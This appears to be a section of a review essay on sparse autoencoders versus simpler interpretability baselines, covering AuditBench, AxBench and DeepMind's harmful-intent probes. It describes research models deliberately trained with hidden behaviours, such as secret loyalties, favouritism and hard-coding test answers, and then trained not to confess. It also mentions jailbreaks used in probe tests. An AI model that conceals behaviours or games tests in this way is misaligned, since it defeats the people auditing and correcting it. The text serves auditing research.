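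Planted secrets may also be easier to find inside a model than ones that arise naturally. Fine-tuning on a small, narrow dataset can leave artificial traces in the activations, which would make methods that read them look better than they are. To reduce this effect in the secret-word and gender models, Cywiński and colleagues mixed at least ten times as many unrelated conversations into the training data.

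### Equal budgets with and without a dictionary

AuditBench comes closer to a fair comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each copy of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. They instilled each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways, which gave 56 models in all.

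The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, working as an agent. The researchers told it that there was a behaviour to find, but not which one. In every run it could chat with the model it was investigating, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. It wrote 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses, and a run succeeded if another language model judged any of them right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tools. The benchmark therefore compares the same investigator with and without a dictionary, using the same number of tokens and guesses.

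With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. The three best tools had a second language model write a wide variety of prompts and return all the answers to the agent:

- continuing raw text without any chat format, 58.0%
- writing the user's next message instead of an answer, 53.2%
- completing an answer whose opening words were already supplied, 51.6%

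When the agent had to write such prompts itself, these techniques did no better than chat. In the search calculation, the second language model lengthens the list and reduces the effort each test takes. It uses computing time to generate ideas, which is difficult for a researcher working alone.

One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and to treat everyone else normally. The agent rarely found it by chatting, and no tool that read activations helped. When the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Nobody had told the agent to look for favouritism, and the method used no dictionary.

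SAEs did best on the model that opposes AI regulation. In one version of this model, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 8 of 16 with the SAE, which had shown it latents about AI governance and criticism of government. If the SAE had made no difference, a gap this wide in its favour would occur in fewer than 1 in 100 comparisons. But Sheshadri and colleagues chose the example from 56 models, and the chance of at least one such gap among that many could be as high as a third. Luck is a less likely explanation because the latents were relevant to the behaviour. Three other tools did better on the same model, with 14 or 15 successes out of 16, and two of them don't read activations.

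This model was also one of the 12 the researchers had used to develop their tools, by checking whether each tool's output pointed to the known behaviour. The agent was blind to that behaviour, but it used tools designed by people who knew it. This small amount of hindsight could have helped any of the tools, but it affects the SAE's best example.

The budgets were equal only in a narrow sense, because the 25,000 tokens exclude everything the tools returned, the work of the second language model, and the cost of training the SAE, which Goodfire had already paid. A stricter test would convert all of this into money and give each side the same total.

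The agent didn't always make good use of what it received, either. On a model trained to cheat on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results, the SAE surfaced latents about the format of competition problems. The agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. A better investigator might have succeeded with the same latents, so the benchmark measures both the SAE and the agent reading it. Real discoveries also depend on both, but human researchers may read latents better than Claude Haiku 4.5 does.

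The results also depend on how the model learned its secret. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that real problems may be more diffuse than planted ones. That could make them harder to find with any method, and there is no obvious way to tell which method's success rate would fall most.

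### Fixing predictions in advance

Researchers can also commit to an analysis before they see the results. For several of its analyses, *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* fixed the quantity to be measured and the rule for judging it before the calculation. One of these analyses compared two predictions of the effect of removing a set of latents selected for a task. The rule required the prediction based on gradients to be more accurate than the one based on a probe, and it was in all four models. This result is about ways of scoring latents, and does not show whether anyone would have thought of the concepts behind them.

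Advance commitment prevents researchers from changing the definition of success, but it can't make them forget a published result, so it is more useful before anyone has seen the findings. A team about to open a new dictionary could first list every concept it would have tested without one, and seal the list. Once causal tests have confirmed some of the dictionary's findings, an outside judge checks how many of those were on the list. That share directly estimates p for the dictionary's findings.

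Suppose 12 of 20 confirmed findings were on the list. The estimated share is 0.6, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.36 to 0.81. With the figures in the cost example, the whole interval lies between the two break-even points, so the list would be a better choice than a new dictionary but a worse choice than a public one.

A vague entry on the sealed list, such as "deception", will match almost anything, so the team would have to describe each concept precisely enough to build a test from it, and the judge would need a rule for near misses. A team that knows somebody will score its list may also write a much longer one than it would ever have worked through.

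The researchers expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to improvise, which was an informal prediction of this kind, and they were wrong. This is good evidence that the answer wasn't obvious to the people best placed to guess it. But they reported the expectation after they knew the result, and hindsight can also distort people's memories of what they expected.

### Investigators that have never read the answer

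A sealed list works only for future findings. For past ones, a language model could stand in for a researcher who doesn't know the result, provided its training data ends early enough. The rhyme result appeared on 27 March 2025, so an agent trained only on earlier text could not have read it. Researchers could give many copies of the agent the same open model to study, preferably Gemma 3 27B, where the newline does control the rhyme. All the copies would have probes, patching and steering, and half would also have a dictionary.

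The results would depend heavily on how the task is worded. "Find out when this model chooses its rhyme" gives the agents the question, while "find out something interesting about this model" may lead neither group to anything relevant. Running both versions would show how much the finding depended on knowing what to ask. If the agents without a dictionary succeed at the first task and fail at the second, the hard part was thinking of the question, and the dictionary should be credited only if it helps with the second task.

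Training dates don't reliably show that an agent hasn't seen a result, because developers often continue to train a model after its main dataset is complete, and later text can enter then. Asking the agent beforehand what it knows about rhyme planning would catch some leaks, but a model can use something it doesn't recall when asked. The people who write the agent's tools also know the answer, and might, without thinking about it, include a convenient function for patching newlines.

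Older agents are also less capable. If both groups fail, the experiment shows only that the agents were too weak. If agents succeeded with the dictionary and failed without it, the result would be more informative, but it would still apply only to those agents. In some AuditBench runs, agents could have the model continue raw text, but in two-thirds of those runs they never did. A researcher in early 2025 with the same simple tools might have been more persistent or had a better idea.

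## What researchers conclude when a simple baseline works

Researchers can accept the result of a test like AuditBench and still disagree about what it implies. If a simple method succeeds, sparse dictionaries may be a poor tool, the task may have been easier than it looked, or interpretability in general may be less useful than its supporters hoped. Much of this debate dates from early 2025, when two large benchmarks compared SAEs with simpler methods on concepts named in advance.

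### Two benchmarks from early 2025

Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether someone who already has ordinary probes gains anything by adding SAE probes. For each of their 113 datasets, they trained five kinds of classifier on the activations, chose the one that scored best on validation data, and recorded its AUROC on separate test data. Then they repeated the procedure with SAE probes among the candidates:

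gain = (test score of the method chosen with SAE probes available) − (test score of the method chosen without them)

This is called the "quiver of arrows" test. The choice depends only on validation data, so researchers can't try many SAEs and report whichever happens to score best on the test data.

When training data were plentiful and balanced, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The score can fall because the method that does best on validation data may do worse on test data. When data were scarce or one class was rare, the procedure chose SAE probes for up to 40 tasks, still with no meaningful gain.

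SAE probes also tended to do worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts. One reason is that a latent may not respond to the new kind of text. The "living room" latent described earlier was tested on French sentences, and it doesn't respond to the French phrase at all.

Bricken and colleagues had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text instead of its activation at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then improved the ordinary probes by letting them learn which tokens to weight most, and the share fell to 8.7%, which means more than half of the apparent wins had come from comparison with a weak baseline.

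The other benchmark, by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, covers steering as well as detection. They took 500 concepts from the labels of latents in the Gemma Scope SAEs and had a language model write texts containing each one. The targeted methods learned from 144 examples per concept. For steering, a judge model gave each answer a score from 0 to 2 for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and reading fluently (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

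score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer scored 1, 2 and 2 gets 1.5, and an answer with any zero gets zero. The table gives averages over two layers in each of two Gemma 2 chat models. ReFT-r1, a method the researchers introduced, trains one direction to both detect and steer.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
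| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | Not tested |

The SAEs' low detection score is mainly a problem with the latents' automatic labels. Choosing the latent with the same labelled examples the other methods used closed about nine-tenths of the gap between the SAEs and the difference of means. Wu and colleagues say that automatic labels tend to describe individual words and miss abstract concepts. Word counts also did surprisingly well, so vocabulary alone must have been enough to identify the concept in many of the test texts.

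A linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than either kind of SAE latent, so the results don't show that every simple method beats an SAE at steering. Choosing latents by how well they detect a concept didn't improve steering.

Better ways of choosing latents have since improved steering results. Peng and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov titled *SAEs are good for steering–if you select the right features*. OpenAI's attribution ranking of misalignment latents, described earlier, also supports selecting latents by their estimated effects. The low steering scores of early 2025 therefore partly reflect how researchers chose latents.

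Progress in detection is less clear. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. The newer ones did only slightly better, and the difference could be due to chance.

### Google DeepMind's negative result

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test on which they had expected SAEs to have an advantage. They trained probes to detect whether a user wants to do harm, using activations from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. To make this difficult, they hid some harmful requests inside jailbreaks and turned others into harmless tasks, such as counting the words in a dangerous request. They kept some of the jailbreaks and harmless tasks out of the training data and included them in the final test.

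The researchers reasoned that a probe limited to a few meaningful latents would be less likely to learn accidental features of the training data. But an ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. The best single latent couldn't fit the training data, and a probe using about 20 latents fit it but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chats closed only about half the gap.

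Smith and colleagues suggest two explanations. Gemma may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the SAE is working as intended and the probe combines many concepts. Or Gemma may represent it as a single concept that the SAE fails to learn. Another of their results at least partly favours the second explanation. They trained a linear probe on the SAE's whole reconstruction, which should still contain any combination of concepts that the SAE had learned. This probe also did worse on the new jailbreaks, so the SAE must have lost some of the relevant information.

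Neel Nanda's team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in it. Besides the experiment, Nanda cited failures on other tasks, known faults such as absorption, and the small number of successes. He thought useful applications would be easier to find if SAEs were as good as people had hoped. The team still recommended SAEs for exploring mysterious failures, having used them to find formatting differences in its own data.

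Work on SAEs continued after research on them became a lower priority. Callum McDougall and Arthur Conmy, who signed the March post, later led Gemma Scope 2, which is larger than the original suite.

In a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes" and argued for a portfolio of methods. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, writes that Nanda considers the most ambitious vision of interpretability probably dead.

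*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, December 2025) cites work on a Claude Sonnet model in which simple steering was more effective than complex methods. The team's accompanying post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, generalizes this into a rule that researchers should start with prompting, steering, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and use more complicated methods only after these have failed.

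### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the benchmark failures of SAEs with their successes. SAEs lost on tasks where the researcher supplies the concept, such as detecting basketball players or making a model less sycophantic, but succeeded on tasks where the researcher has to find the concept. A concept is "unknown" in this sense if the researcher can't say in advance that it answers the question. Surprise, for example, is a familiar concept, but people may not know that it predicts how many people click on a headline.

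Peng and colleagues also explain why SAEs should do worse than baselines on known concepts. A reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, so a classifier has less information to use. Prompting is a strong baseline for steering because developers train chat models to follow instructions. They don't claim that SAEs are useless for known concepts, and they acknowledge that someone could accept the distinction but still think the most important problems involve known concepts.

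The distinction accounts well for the two benchmarks and DeepMind's test. It is harder to tell whether it also explains the successes. Researchers had compared SAEs with many strong baselines on known concepts but with few on unknown ones, so an SAE could look better at discovery simply because it faced fewer strong baselines. The cases in earlier sections help separate these explanations.

A researcher can use patching to test whether the model chooses its rhyme early or late, without ever thinking of "rabbit". Peng and colleagues describe a broader task, finding out which concepts the model represents after the first line. That question has countless possible answers, and the "rabbit" latent surprised the researchers who found it, so rhyme planning at first seems to require discovering an unknown concept.

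Emergent misalignment only partly fits Peng and colleagues' distinction between discovering unknown concepts and acting on known ones. The toxic persona latent was close to a concept that researchers had already named, but researchers used the dictionary to discover the roles of sarcasm and the weakened assistant persona, as Peng and colleagues would expect. The direction that Soligo and colleagues found fits neither category, because they could control misalignment with it before they knew what concept it represented.

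Model diffing is the hardest case to reconcile with the distinction between known and unknown concepts. Peng and colleagues count Jiang and colleagues' work as a success with unknown concepts, but Kempf and colleagues' language-model pipeline did about as well without a dictionary.

The distinction is therefore a better guide to where SAEs will lose than to where they will be the best choice. The labels that hurt SAEs in AxBench are also a problem for people searching for unknown concepts, who rely on the same labels. Checking each proposed concept against the data catches labels that suggest something false, but not misleading labels that cause someone to overlook an important latent.

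### Two ways to read a good baseline

In an exchange with Nanda and others on X, which he copied into the comments on the DeepMind post, Sam Marks argues that the test provides little evidence about SAEs. Even if an SAE divided activations perfectly into concepts, probes using a few of its latents might handle new jailbreaks no better than ordinary probes do. Kantamneni and colleagues concede something similar about their own benchmark. Marks thinks a fairer test would let a person inspect the latents and remove the irrelevant ones first.

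Nanda replied that detecting harmful intent matters in practice, so a tool that fails at it is less useful whatever the reason. He would have been satisfied if SAEs had come close to the probes, but he took the size of the gap as a sign that the SAEs had missed the right concepts.

Another commenter objected that the labels define harmful intent as people understand it, while the SAE may have found a slightly different concept that the model uses. The commenter suggested predicting whether the model will refuse a request, since the model's concept should matter more there.

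Marks then distinguishes two conclusions that a good baseline can support:

- The task was less impressive than it seemed, so success at it is weaker evidence that SAEs are useful.
- Interpretability beats other methods less often than people thought, so the whole field is less important.

The conclusion depends on the baseline. Semantic search involves no interpretability, so Marks thinks its success in a model-auditing exercise counts almost entirely against interpretability in general, rather than against SAEs in particular. When a linear probe revealed a misleading punctuation cue, someone had to study what the probe's direction responds to. That is arguably interpretability too, so the result mostly favors another interpretability method over SAEs. But Marks doesn't count a probe as interpretability if people use it only to classify, so on his view DeepMind's result weakens the case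 for interpretability in general on that task, not just for SAEs.

Marks also disagrees about what interpretability is for. He attributes only about 35% of its expected value to finding problems nobody anticipated, and suspects that others in the discussion attribute nearly all of it to that. He thinks most of the value lies in overseeing what a model does internally when no dataset isolates the relevant part. His example is a model that may only be telling users what they already believe.

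One reply is that this situation might not arise in practice if researchers put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability. In Marks's example, they could collect questions where the user is wrong about something easy to check. They would then have to trust a probe trained on those questions to work on questions that nobody can check. DeepMind's probes generalised well to new jailbreaks, which is mildly encouraging, but the researchers knew the correct labels for those too.

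Another participant sees SAEs as one unsupervised learning method among others, comparable to clustering. In this view, such methods are good for a first look at a model or dataset, but they leave strange gaps and draw boundaries in awkward places. Once someone has a hypothesis, a method that uses labelled data will probably give better results. The participant likes the CLT papers but isn't sure that SAEs generate better hypotheses than methods that need only a model's answers and no expensive training.

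Marks largely agrees, and says he already treated SAEs as a sophisticated form of clustering. He thinks that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, rough and incomplete interpretability should be useful already. The disappointing results matter more to people who hoped to check that a model is safe using a complete and accurate list of everything it represents.

Tom McGrath defended unsupervised learning more strongly, calling it "the only way to actually learn something new". That goes too far, since researchers used patching, without a dictionary, to discover that sentiment is stored at commas. Conmy, by contrast, wrote on the day the CLT papers appeared that he had become less optimistic about interpretability in general, and that SAEs were still underperforming for the amount invested in them, even with that day's progress.

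### What the results mean for credit, training and funding

Some of this disagreement comes from people answering different questions. One is whether a dictionary deserves credit for a past finding, and another is whether that finding is evidence for using dictionaries. SAE latents still deserve credit for leading Kantamneni and colleagues to the full stops in ChatGPT's texts, but the group's later success with a probe weakens the finding as evidence for SAEs. In *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, Marks argues that researchers can validate an insight by using it to solve a problem that nobody else can solve, even a toy problem. A simple baseline that solves the same problem removes this kind of support.

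Whether to train a dictionary for a new model depends on the questions researchers expect to ask about it. If they can name every concept in advance, AxBench suggests using targeted methods. Wu and colleagues paid less than $0.00006 per generated example, so at 144 examples per concept, training data for all 16,000 concepts in their larger dataset would cost under $140. But they took those concepts from SAE labels, so they still relied on a dictionary for the list. A language model could write such a list instead, though they didn't test how much it would miss.

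*Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, the sequel to Marks's post, argues that standard machine-learning techniques are better for problems that people can readily detect in a model's behaviour. This favours examining activations when the answers look normal, as with the Gemma model that secretly assumed its user was female, but it doesn't settle which tool to use on them. Smith and colleagues suggest looking for much cheaper ways to train SAEs of acceptable quality. That would make sense if people mainly want a first look at a model, because they could then correct the SAE's mistakes with methods that use labelled data.

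DeepMind's rule of trying simple methods first saves effort, but it can also end an investigation too early. One test problem suggested in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* is to stop emergent misalignment without changing the training data. Subtracting a difference of means already achieves much of this, so a team following the rule might never have looked for the weakened assistant persona. The post does allow curiosity-driven exploration, provided that researchers limit the time they spend on it and check the results on a concrete task.

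Funders also have to consider methods that don't exist yet. Smith and colleagues say it is extremely hard to tell which faults of SAEs are fundamental and which are fixable. They would like less work on improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and more on understanding why SAEs fail at practical tasks. They cite Matryoshka SAEs as an encouraging example, since these made substantial progress on absorption with a fairly small change to training.

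How much a good baseline should reduce funding for interpretability depends on what the funder values. Suppose baselines halve the value of interpretability for finding unanticipated problems and don't affect its other uses. If finding those problems makes up 35% of interpretability's value, which is Marks's figure, the total value falls by 17.5%. For a funder who values interpretability only for finding such problems, it falls by 50%.

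A funder might also move money between interpretability methods without leaving the field. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that the field's best techniques tend to be ones that can directly improve models, in response to people who regard interpretability as mere analysis. ReFT-r1 is a modest example, since it steers with a single direction and outperformed SAEs in AxBench, although prompting outperformed both.

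A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects to the demand for practical results, arguing that people can hardly ever predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. The commenter asks how Newton or Darwin could have done so before they had their theories. This is a good reason to fund some research with no obvious application. But it applies equally to any method that might lead to a surprising discovery, so it gives a funder no reason to prefer sparse dictionaries.
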